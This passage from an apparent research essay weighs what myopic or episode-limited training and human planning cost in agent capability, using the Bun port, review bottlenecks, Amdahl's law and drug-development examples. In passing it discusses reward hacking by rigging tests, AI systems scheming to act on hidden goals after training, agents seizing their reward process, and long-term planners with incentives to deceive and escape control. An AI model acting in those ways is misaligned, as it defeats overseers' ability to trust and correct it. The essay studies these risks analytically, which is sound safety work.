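The sessions would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of the original. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, which would cost $600,000 at $100 an hour and 2,000 hours each. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and sells the model, so his estimate isn't independent. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, confirmed that the port is in use by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the released version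 of Anthropic's coding tool.

The port is strong evidence that agents can complete very large projects in short sessions when an existing program defines what the result should do, but much weaker evidence about new projects. Sumner made the main decisions himself, to translate everything at once and keep the old design, and spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows and correcting their instructions. Nobody has run the same port with one agent working continuously, so it isn't known how much, if at all, dividing the work hurt performance.

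### Workers without long training

Teams like Sumner's are short-horizon systems only in how the developer uses them. Today's leading coding models were trained with agentic reinforcement learning, and they draw on that training when they trace a crash through several files or write clear notes for the next session. If long-horizon training gave a model a tendency to carry out plans that nobody approved, running it in short sessions would give it less opportunity to act on the tendency but would not remove it.

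To judge how much short-horizon training limits a team, we need results from teams whose workers never had long training. The GPT-3 experiments qualify, because OpenAI had trained that model only to predict the next token. The million-step puzzle comes close, because GPT-4.1 mini is not one of the models trained to reason at length and each call made a single move, although OpenAI may have used longer tasks somewhere in its training. GPT-3 did poorly, while GPT-4.1 mini solved the puzzle perfectly. This difference is weak evidence about training horizons, because GPT-3 was a much weaker model and its experiments used no voting. Neither test involved anything like research or engineering.

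Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how well voting could make up for short training. If short training lowered a worker's accuracy on each step from 99.9% to 90%, a developer could restore the team's reliability with about three times as many votes. If it lowered accuracy to 60%, the team would need 70 times as many, and below 50% no number of votes would help. These figures assume that errors are independent and that somebody has already defined the steps. Short training probably does the most damage where neither is true, such as in deciding which experiment to run next.

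A direct test would train two versions of one base model on the same software tasks, one with myopic training and an overseer's approval, the other with ordinary training on outcomes. Each version would then supply all the workers for a port of a smaller program, with the same guide, reviewers and tests. The differences in faults and in computing used would show how much a team's success depends on the long-horizon training of its members.

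## What does it cost to keep people as the planners?

A developer who doesn't want any model to plan over weeks can have a person do the planning. The person chooses a subgoal, gives it to an AI system as a short task, checks the result and chooses the next subgoal. Sumner ran the Bun port roughly this way, and many people already use coding agents like this. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that across about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

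When a person does the planning, the system waits whenever that person is busy or asleep. The person can carefully review only so many results in a day. If the person chooses a bad subgoal, the system carries it out anyway. And the project never tries a strategy the person wouldn't have thought of or accepted.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, limits how much faster a job can get when only part of it speeds up. Let $h$ be the share of a project's time that goes to human planning and review, and let the AI workers do everything else $k$ times as fast as before. Then

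$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{h + \dfrac{1-h}{k}}$$

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and planning and review take 20 of them. Workers who are twice as fast cut the other 80 days to 40, so the project takes 60 days, a speed-up of 1.7. Workers who are ten times as fast bring it down to 28 days, a speed-up of 3.6. Even with infinitely fast workers, the project still takes 20 days, so the speed-up can never exceed 5.

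Running several projects at once keeps the planner busy while agents work, but it doesn't raise the limit. Each project still needs 20 days of the planner's time, so the planner can finish at most five in 100 days.

The limit depends on how long the tasks are, because the person has to explain and check each one. Suppose explaining and checking take 12 minutes for a task of any length, and reading the result takes another three minutes for every hour of work in it. If a task would take a skilled person $L$ hours, the human share is $0.2/L + 0.05$.

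| Length of each task | Share of the work left to people | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 45% | 2.2 |
| 1 hour | 25% | 4 |
| 1 hour 20 minutes | 20% | 5 |
| 4 hours | 10% | 10 |
| 8 hours | 7.5% | 13 |
| 40 hours | 5.5% | 18 |

Longer tasks help a great deal at first. Later the reading time dominates, and no task length gets past a speed-up of 20.

Short-horizon training can therefore slow work even when a person does all the planning. If it left a system able to finish only one-hour tasks by itself, when ordinary training would have let it finish eight-hour tasks, the greatest possible speed-up would be 4 times instead of 13 times. The minutes used to calculate these figures are invented, but any fixed amount of time spent on each task has this effect.

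The table also leaves out the time people spend stepping in while a task is running. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's own researchers use coding agents. An automated classifier judged which tasks succeeded and how long a person would have needed for them. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If half of all four-hour tasks need a 20-minute intervention, the human share rises from 10% to about 14%, and the limit falls from 10 to 7. An agent that gets stuck at midnight may also lose the whole night waiting for someone to step in.

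### Review at twice the volume

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. Output was measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

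The company reached its target in the tenth month. In April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the early-2025 figure of 21.2. Other things changed over the same period, and the researchers' main estimate of the gain from the tools alone is lower, about 1.5 times.

The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level because there were more developers and each opened more requests. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load doubled. The table shows how the reviews changed.

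| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Given a written comment by a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |

Judging by these figures, a reviewer's capacity for careful reading seems to have hardly changed. The number of requests that received a written human comment grew by about two thirds (21% of 3.1 is 0.65, compared with 0.39 before), slightly more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. To keep commenting on 39% of requests, each reviewer would have had to do twice as much careful reading. The company avoided the limit in Amdahl's law by having people review less, which lowered $h$.

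Any damage from this was too small or too slow to show in the data. Developers merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that undid an earlier change didn't rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but add that such measures miss serious failures in use and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so they regard its gain as an upper bound for other firms.

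Results take longer to get through review as reviewers get busier, even while reviewers still have spare time. If a reviewer can handle ten results an hour and they arrive at random, a standard formula from queueing theory gives an average delay, including the review itself, of $1/(10 - \lambda)$ hours, where $\lambda$ is the number that arrive per hour. The average delay is 12 minutes at five arrivals an hour, half an hour at eight, and two hours at nine and a half. A developer who keeps the planner fully occupied will therefore have agents that mostly wait or build on work nobody has checked. At the company, pull requests written with AI took about 20% longer than others to go from the first human review to merging, after allowing for their size.

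Public code shows a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI involvement, a rate that has barely changed since early 2024. The rate for AI pull requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. The rate for the same kind of developer was about 50% in early 2024, before the agents arrived, so their work was already reviewed less than average. In popular open-source projects, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of about 33,600 pull requests written by agents, though somebody may have read them without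 leaving a comment.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the gains from writing code through to releasing software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, including agents that work on their own, made 180% more commits (saved changes to a program). But they worked on only about 50% more projects and published about 30% more releases, the versions that users install.

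The economists explain this with a model in which each stage combines AI output from the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, on a scale where 0 means that extra code is useless without extra human effort. A simplified version with a single stage is

$$Y = \left(0.8\,X^{-3} + 0.2\,E^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $Y$ is finished output, $X$ is code, $E$ is human effort, all three start at 1, and the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. The weights of 0.8 and 0.2 are invented to match the 100-day project. If $X$ grows without limit while $E$ stays at 1, output rises only to $0.2^{-1/3}$, or 1.7. This is much lower than Amdahl's limit of five because the calculation holds human effort fixed, whereas Amdahl's law lets people spend the hours they save on coding on planning and review.

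Review may not explain the whole gap between commits and releases. Demirer and colleagues also found that more new apps appeared on four large app marketplaces, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. Some of the extra code may have gone into projects that weren't worth releasing, and better reviewers would not have changed that.

### What an auditor has to know

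Coding companies can at least test the code they don't review. The planner's job is harder when people have only their own judgement to tell a good step from a bad one, and process-based supervision was designed for that situation. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, described a version that he credits mainly to Paul Christiano. It works like MONA with spot checks. The AI thinks in a sealed environment and prints out a proposed step, people carry out the step, and an overseer rates a random sample of the printouts. Ought wanted people to be able to follow the AI's reasoning, but Karnofsky's version lets the AI think unobserved for five hours, as long as it can't affect anything outside during that time.

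Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who analysed this proposal, agrees that it stops training from rewarding an AI for gaining money or influence through its real actions. He compares two imagined companies, one that requires process-based supervision and one that builds the most capable system it can. With today's systems, he thinks the supervised company might do as well or even better. As AI approaches the ability to transform the economy, he expects the supervised company to fall so far behind that he doubts its system could get anything significant done.

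Byrnes attributes the loss mainly to the auditor's lack of context. In his example, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This might be an excellent idea, but an auditor can't tell without knowing the state of the design and a good deal of metallurgy. The AI isn't working towards an aeroplane that flies, so the audits have to steer it, and the auditor must pick the one useful email out of perhaps a million that look equally sensible.

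This differs from Ngo's objection that the supervisor must predict consequences, because here the supervisor doesn't know what has already happened. Catching up can take a long time. Suppose a project consists of one-hour steps, and before judging each step an auditor spends 0.02 hours (about a minute) reading up on every step so far. Auditing a 50-step project then takes 0.02 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 25.5 hours, about half as long as the work. Auditing 100 steps takes 101 hours, longer than the work itself.

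Byrnes adds that the problem is worse for steps whose only purpose is to learn something. Much of the work on a project is figuring out what is going on, and most of that happens in the head of whoever is doing the work. An outsider who doesn't know what is puzzling the AI can't see why a particular measurement would help. Like Farquhar and colleagues, Byrnes expects audits to rule out moves such as AlphaGo's 37th. He thinks giving the auditors AI assistants and more time would reduce this loss but not remove it.

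By Byrnes's account, Karnofsky expects a smaller loss of capability and a larger gain in safety. Karnofsky thinks it is a tolerable problem if an AI learns to make its proposals look better than they are, because this isn't the kind of habit that leads an AI to escape human control. Byrnes accepts that point but still expects a capable AI to develop preferences about the longer term, which the audits might not reveal.

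Byrnes's argument is most convincing when the auditors are outsiders who see one step at a time. A planner who follows the project from the start reads each step only once, which takes about two hours for 100 steps. The planner also knows what is still puzzling, because working that out is part of planning. But the planner has to keep up with the agents. If they do a week's work overnight, the planner will be an outsider to most of that work.

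### Research without a director

If people's planning adds little, agents should manage nearly as well without it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested this by giving agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public, one on how language models take on personas and the other on detecting when new data no longer resemble a model's training data. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 received six days, $3,000 of model use, specialised processors for experiments and web access. One of the original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

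Both authors rejected the papers, giving the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had nevertheless done all the engineering by themselves, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. Of the 11 colleagues who had predicted whether the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, nine had expected them to. The authors were impressed by the literature reviews and noticed that the agents had started with hypotheses much like their own.

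The agents failed at planning. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours for exploring different approaches but settled on one after five. Both agents tested ambitious ideas on small or artificial data, got discouraging results and dropped the ideas within the first ten hours. Neither changed direction fundamentally after that, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Their own automated reviewer rejected every draft, and they responded by narrowing the claims and adding caveats.

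The researchers repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software, and found nearly all the same failures. The evidence is still thin, because it covers only two questions and the graders, who had their own answers to those questions, knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also didn't run a version in which a person directed the agent, so the experiment shows where the agents were weak but not how much direction would have helped. They plan to test newer models.

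The cost of keeping people as planners is how much more agents would achieve on their own, with the best available training, than people and agents achieve together. These agents came from companies that train heavily on long tasks, yet they still planned badly on open-ended research. A company that kept a researcher in charge of such a project would therefore have given up little.

### How little direction is enough?

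Anthropic has published the best example of sparse direction. *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which agents worked on an AI safety problem, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The experiment measured how much of the gap they could close between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring rule, and the agents designed every experiment.

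The scoring rule probably explains much of the difference between this result and the two rejected papers. After each experiment, the score showed the agents whether they were making progress, which the agents in the other study couldn't judge. Writing one good scoring rule may take a person a few days, and the rule may then guide hundreds of hours of work. But somebody has to know in advance what success looks like, and the agents will exploit any flaw in the rule. Anthropic also notes that the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

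People could direct the work only occasionally even without a scoring rule. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the automated reviews raised many of the same faults as the human experts, such as hand-picked test cases, but listed them next to trivial ones, and the agents treated them all alike. A person could have marked the fatal faults in a few minutes. Ten half-hour discussions would take five hours, or 1% of a 500-hour research project, which would allow a speed-up of up to 100 times. But Kirgis and colleagues could have done this quickly only because they had already spent months on the same question. Somebody new to it would have needed some of that time first, which is Byrnes's point about context.

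Anthropic found a similar effect in its analysis of Claude Code sessions. Claude does more work per instruction when the user knows more about the subject. This fits the idea that a few well-informed instructions can direct a lot of work, though experts may also choose different tasks.

The leading laboratories still give their AI systems more than sparse direction. Anthropic rates its own AI research and development on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no person involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude reached AL4 in 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above and none reached AL5, so more than 64% was at AL3, where the AI does large parts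 of a task under close human direction. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as chat messages, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

In a rough calculation, the work that people direct closely limits speed more than the work Claude leads. Suppose a person supplies 5% of the labour when Claude leads and 25% everywhere else. Claude leads on 26% of the work today, so the human share is 0.26 × 5% + 0.74 × 25%, or about 20%, which again limits the speedup to fivefold. If Claude led on 60% of the work, the human share would be 13% and the limit would be 7.7. If Claude still led on only 26% but needed no supervision there, the limit would rise only from 5 to 5.4.

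OpenAI's researchers are in a similar position. By mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 working days for every day of human labour. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Anthropic predicts that code review will become a bottleneck if people can't keep pace with Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company already has this problem and calls it a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

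Whether human direction improves quality depends on how good the person's judgement is. Anthropic examined 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, then compared the answers with what the researcher did. It judged the best model of November 2025 better than the researcher 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 better 64% of the time. These results show that people make planning mistakes a model could have caught, but not that models plan better in general, because the researcher was already known to have chosen poorly at these moments. A planner who asks the model for suggestions before choosing can avoid some of these mistakes without handing over the decision.

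Machines can do some of the checking too. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chat service, in code that skilled engineers had written. Its monitoring of agents relies even more on automation. According to Mint, the system flags about 100,000 records of agent activity each week for further automated review, and about 50 reach a person. People's attention therefore no longer limits speed, but safety now depends on models picking out the records that people need to see.

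All these figures come from systems with long-horizon training, which probably need less direction than a myopically trained system would. A person planning for myopic workers would be nearer the top of the table of task lengths, and would have to explain and check every hour of work. The cost should therefore be modest for projects with a clear test of success, where one rule can direct many short tasks. It should be much higher for work like the two research papers, where someone who understands the whole project has to look at each result before the next task can begin.

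## What is lost if the horizon ends with the episode?

People who do the planning for short-horizon systems have to explain and check every small task. A developer can save much of that time by letting the agent plan within a whole episode but giving it no credit for anything that happens afterwards. In the patch-or-tests example, an agent with this horizon compares the full returns of 4 and 10 and writes the tests, which avoids the one-step agent's loss of 6.

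The agent also regains the incentive to rig the tests, because the reward of 10 arrives before the episode ends. Limiting the horizon to the episode doesn't discourage a multi-step reward hack that is rewarded within the episode. It does remove the incentive to prepare for anything after the episode, such as behaving well in training in order to act on other goals later.

An agent whose horizon ends with the episode loses reward when work in one episode would help in later ones. Suppose the agent could write a guide to the program during the repair, which would lower its reward from 10 to 9 but add 0.5 to each of ten later repairs. Writing the guide would increase total reward by 4, but the agent would never learn to do it.

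Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, gives a starker example in *Scheming AIs* (2023). Each day is an episode, and the agent can either take a reward of 1 or give 10 to the next day's agent. Over 30 days, always taking the 1 earns 30, while always giving earns 290. For safety, the developer wants the agent to take the 1, for the same reason that Hubinger wanted an agent that presses his button. But on a 30-day project, that behaviour misses about 90% of the possible reward.

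### Where an episode really ends

Developers usually call a natural unit, such as one conversation or one game, an episode. Carlsmith distinguishes this from the "incentivized episode", the period over which training penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If a company trained a sales agent on whether customers renewed three months later, the incentivized episode would last three months, even if the company called each phone call an episode.

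Carlsmith reports experiments by Krueger and colleagues (2020) on a choice like the one between taking 1 and giving 10. Simple policy-gradient training, which makes actions more likely when they earn high reward, learned to take. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns, sometimes learned to give, although the researchers had set it to ignore later episodes. In one set of runs, two of the five agents gave almost 90% of the time. An agent that usually gives also usually receives the previous day's gift, so it tends to record high rewards on the days when it gives.

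Selection between models can also favor agents that plan beyond the current episode. If a developer trains 1,000 agents on 100 games each and keeps the one that does best in the last game, an agent that sacrifices early games to prepare for the last one has an advantage. A developer who wants to limit an agent's horizon to the episode therefore has to check the whole training process.

### The boxed agent

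Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent whose safety depends on the episode limit. Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets 0 for every remaining step. A plan to gain power outside the room can't help the agent, because it could only succeed after the last reward.

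At the start of each episode, the agent picks the model of the world that best fits its experience and follows the plan that would earn the most in that episode if the model were true. It remembers everything from earlier episodes, so it still learns over time. But it has no reason to give up reward in one episode to learn something for later ones. If each round in the purification example were a separate episode, the agent could use the known method forever.

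A human mentor makes up for this by choosing the actions in some episodes. The chance that the mentor takes over an episode is proportional to how much the agent expects to learn from it, capped at 1. The agent has only a finite amount to learn, so mentor-led episodes become rare. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, which they call human-level intelligence. They suspect, but don't prove, that it would do far better, for instance by proposing groundbreaking cancer research after reading enough data.

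The proof assumes that the possibilities the agent considers include both the true world and the mentor's way of acting. To guarantee this, the agent would have to consider and simulate something like every computable world, so the authors call the design "wildly intractable". The agent also compares every possible plan, and ten possible actions at each of 20 steps give 10²⁰ plans. The safety proof further assumes that an accurate model takes more memory if it lets events outside the room affect present rewards. The authors' evidence is that successful agents on a standard set of test problems used more memory in larger environments, which is only loosely related to this assumption. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), still describes the agent as impractical.

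In the discussion of Cohen's post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, objected that the agent is useful only for questions whose answers the operator can judge before leaving. He imagined an operator with worrying symptoms who asks whether to seek emergency care. Even if the right answer is yes, the agent would say no, because a yes would make the operator leave and the rewards would stop. Paul Christiano thought the main problem with competitiveness was that the agent gives answers that look good to a person instead of answers that are good. He expected anyone who relied on it to fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers.

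Cohen replied that a user could run many episodes. A cancer researcher could ask the agent for a proposal, leave, test it, and come back knowing more about why it failed. The researcher would become harder to fool each time, so a correct idea should eventually appear. But the researcher would then do the long-horizon learning instead of the agent, and each cycle would take as long as the experiment.

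Cohen also described an earlier idea for using results that arrive late. Before leaving the room, the operator has to predict the answer to a randomly chosen question about the outside world, such as whether a compound suppresses a particular protein. Someone checks the prediction later and turns its score into the agent's reward. The agent has no reason to influence the outside world, because it assumes its advice can't change the true answers. But with a simple scoring rule, it might tell the operator to predict that every compound will fail, since most do. Cohen thought a better scoring rule could help but didn't have much confidence in the idea.

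The sealed room probably reduces the agent's capability more than limiting the horizon to the episode does. An agent in the room can't search the web, email a supplier or collect soil samples. A developer could restore these abilities by opening the room while keeping the episode limit, but the safety proof would no longer apply, because the agent could affect the outside world while it was still collecting rewards.

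### Projects that outlast the episode

Training takes many rounds of episodes. If each round has to wait for the previous one to finish, a year allows 52,560 rounds of ten-minute episodes, 365 of one-day episodes or 12 of one-month episodes. Running thousands of copies at once provides more data per round but no more rounds. Carlsmith considers training an AI to maximise a company's profit over the next year and concludes that there isn't enough time to do it with year-long episodes.

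Shorter episodes can teach such an agent to damage the company. Suppose an agent runs a shop in 30-day episodes. Cutting customer service would save $5,000 this month but lose $2,000 of sales in each of the next 12 months. Training rewards the agent for saving the $5,000, and the company ends up $19,000 worse off. The developer could add a charge for lost goodwill at the end of the episode. But someone would have to estimate the future loss, as the overseer does in MONA, though at the end of the episode rather than at each step.

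Developing a drug takes much longer, but it produces many intermediate results. The times in the table are rough.

| Result | When it arrives | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Computer estimate of how well a molecule binds to its target | Minutes | Whether the estimate is right |
| Laboratory tests on proteins and cells | Days to weeks | What happens in a living body |
| Animal studies | Months | Whether people respond like the animals |
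| First trials in people | About a year | Whether the drug works well enough |
| Large trials | Several years | Rare or late side effects |

An agent with week-long episodes could learn from computer estimates and some laboratory tests. Cohen suggests a fully automatic version, in which a machine makes the protein that the agent's text specifies, measures how it behaves and gives the reward.

Training on early results can recover a lot of capability. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate molecules would work in patients, and a quick test passes 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Then 8 good molecules and 99 bad ones pass, so the share that would work rises from 1% to 7.5%. But training on the test can't teach the agent to tell the 8 from the 99, and heavy training may teach it to find molecules that pass for reasons unrelated to whether they work in patients.

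Choosing which biological process to target is harder still, because the large trials that show whether the choice was right come last. In a week-long episode, an overseer could reward a well-argued choice, but the reward would be only as reliable as the overseer's judgment of the argument.

### Long-term goals from short episodes

Carlsmith asks whether a developer can get long-term work out of an AI without giving it long-term goals. Making episodes longer carries some risk, because an agent trained on month-long episodes would have a reason to help take over its reward process if doing so increased its reward within the month. Training still puts no direct pressure on the agent to care about anything after the episode ends, but Carlsmith suspects that longer episodes make longer-term goals somewhat more likely, because the agent gets used to thinking about distant consequences.

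Another option is to keep episodes short and rely on approval, as MONA does. A manager could review the shop agent's work every day and rate how much it will help next year's profit. If the agent learns to care only about the ratings, it still has a short horizon. But if the manager judges well and is hard to manipulate, the agent might do as well or better by caring about next year's profit, because it wouldn't waste effort guessing what the manager wants. The company would then have a more capable agent, but training would have given it the long-term goal that the short episodes were supposed to prevent.

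Carlsmith thinks this second outcome could be riskier than training on long episodes. The manager's ratings now determine how far ahead the agent learns to think, so the length of the episode no longer limits it. Ratings based on predictions are also less precise than real results. A manager may foresee that a plan will make the company successful in three years but not that it will also seriously harm other people. A reward given after three years could take the harm into account.

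Even so, Carlsmith doubts that much of the most urgent work needs long-term goals. He thinks AI systems could do a lot of safety research by writing papers under supervision, running short experiments, finding bugs and testing security. For a harder task, he gives the example of making a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically. A person who doesn't know how to do this might still recognise a good plan and good next steps. An AI that aims only for a high rating on each suggestion could then guide the person through the task.

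This is his answer to Yudkowsky's argument that far-sighted results need far-sighted reasoning somewhere. The AI does reason about next year, but only because good reasoning earns a high rating today. If the person rating it is easily persuaded, the AI will produce attractive plans that don't work. That makes it less capable, but it doesn't mean the AI is planning to take power.

The example works only if people can check the plan. Carlsmith concedes that some tasks may be too hard for people to supervise, and that developers may be unable to control which goals their systems acquire. It may also be easy to turn a powerful short-horizon system into a dangerous long-term planner, and training directly on long-term results may work better. If it does, short-horizon training would sacrifice some capability, but the example doesn't include an estimate of how much.

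### A legal limit on long-term planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposed that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Such agents would have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and the authors think tests are unlikely to reveal this. *Existential risks from AI?* (2024), a blog post about the article, quotes its example of an agent trained to maximise profit on an online retail platform.

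How much the ban would restrict training depends on how long a horizon regulators allow. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a statement from the research centre where Cohen worked, describes these agents as capable of strategic thought and action over extended periods. The ban would not affect coding agents if "extended" meant a year, but it could rule out training an agent on a whole research experiment if it meant a day.

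A rule based only on the length of training episodes would also fail to cover the shop agent that learned from daily ratings to care about next year's profit. A rule based on what a system can do would cover it, but could also cover useful agents whose developers never trained them on long-term results. Later proposals use other measures. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would measure and control an AI system's agency separately from its intelligence. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating agents according to the sequences of actions they take on their own.

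The loss from a ban would be greatest where results arrive late and nobody can judge the steps in advance, as in choosing a drug target. Countries that ignored the ban would have an advantage in that kind of work.

### How long episodes are today

Published training episodes are short. The 64-turn software repairs in Zhang's survey run to about 131,000 tokens each, which takes about 44 minutes at an assumed 50 tokens a second. The household tasks used to test step-level credit allow at most 50 steps. These figures come mostly from published research, and the leading companies may train on longer episodes.

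Ordinary training already stops credit at the end of the episode, so a rule requiring this would remove almost nothing from today's systems. The best available measurement of the gain from extending credit further comes from Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, who credited early attempts at a task with rewards from later ones. This raised the share of tasks solved by the third attempt by 12 to 19 percentage points. However, they did this by treating three attempts as one longer episode, which an episode limit would still allow.

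Agents can also finish projects much longer than a typical published training episode. The Bun port took 11 days and was done in short sessions that passed information through files. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied did worse, because they stopped exploring too early in their six-day projects. If their training never rewarded a first-day choice for its effect on a paper finished on the sixth day, longer episodes might have taught them to keep exploring.

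Such training would be expensive but possible. At the study's limit of $3,000 per run, 10,000 six-day episodes would cost up to $30 million in model use, and with 1,000 running at once they would take 60 days. The developer would also have to pay for specialised processors and find a reliable way to grade 10,000 papers. A large company could probably afford week-long episodes, so it would lose little from the episode limit on projects of that length. Year-long episodes would still be infeasible, even if the law allowed them.

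## How much valuable work needs long-horizon coherence?

The harm from a short training horizon depends on how much valuable work needs long-horizon coherence. In such work, somebody has to keep decisions consistent and repair earlier mistakes from the start of a long project to its end. An episode limit of a week does little harm if most valuable projects take less than a week, and a limit of an hour does little harm if people can cut most projects into hour-long jobs. The share of work that needs long-horizon coherence can look small or nearly total, depending on whether one counts hours, finished products or money.

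### Hours, products and money

Suppose a consultancy sells market reports for $6,000 each, and each report takes 40 hours of labour at $100 an hour. Staff spend 32 of those hours on half-hour jobs such as finding a figure or drawing a chart. One consultant spends the other eight working out what the client needs to know, keeping definitions consistent across chapters, and dropping a chapter when new data undermine it. Without those eight hours of work, the report contradicts itself and the client refuses to pay.

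Short tasks make up 80% of the hours, but no report can be completed with short tasks alone, because every report has to be coherent as a whole. Suppose an AI system does all the half-hour jobs well, costs almost nothing to run, and keeps the whole report coherent one time in four. Without the system, the company earns $2,000 on each report. With the system and the consultant together, it earns $5,200, since it pays for only eight hours of labour. If it leaves everything to the system, it earns $1,500 on average, less than it made without the system.

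### Tasks and whole projects

Two benchmarks from 2025 try to measure AI on paid work, and they use different units. For OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experienced professionals in 44 occupations to turn pieces of their own work into tasks. People in these occupations work mostly on computers and together earn about $3 trillion a year in the United States. Each task is a written request, often with files attached, for a finished piece of work such as a report or a spreadsheet. A professional needs about seven hours for the average task and several weeks for the longest.

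Other professionals from the same occupation then compared unlabeled work from a model and the human expert. On a set of 220 tasks, they rated the work of the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's 47.6% of the time.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 whole projects that had already been finished, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and product design. The projects had taken freelancers a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours. Each agent received the original brief and files, and human evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects.

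Scores on whole projects have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, or about 38 of 240 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1% for Fable 5. These models ran with better supporting software than earlier ones, so the models themselves account for only part of the rise.

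Task length probably explains only a little of the gap between 47.6% and 2.5%, because the median freelance project takes only a few hours longer than the average GDPval task. But the freelance projects include a lot of design, audio and video work, while Mazeika and colleagues describe the GDPval tasks as closer to writing, web search and administration, where models were already strong.

Neither benchmark tests much of the consultant's job. Patwardhan and colleagues put the full context of each task in the request, though they note that in real life it often takes effort to find out what to work on. When they supplied less context, the model did worse. They also left out tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require human interaction and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's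 position in search results. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI systems that do better on these benchmarks to be more useful in practice. But they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do whole jobs.

Another weakness of GDPval's dollar values is that they treat every hour in an occupation as equally valuable. Patwardhan and colleagues multiply the hours a task takes by the occupation's median wage. The consultant's eight hours would therefore count for no more than any other eight, even though the sale depends on them.

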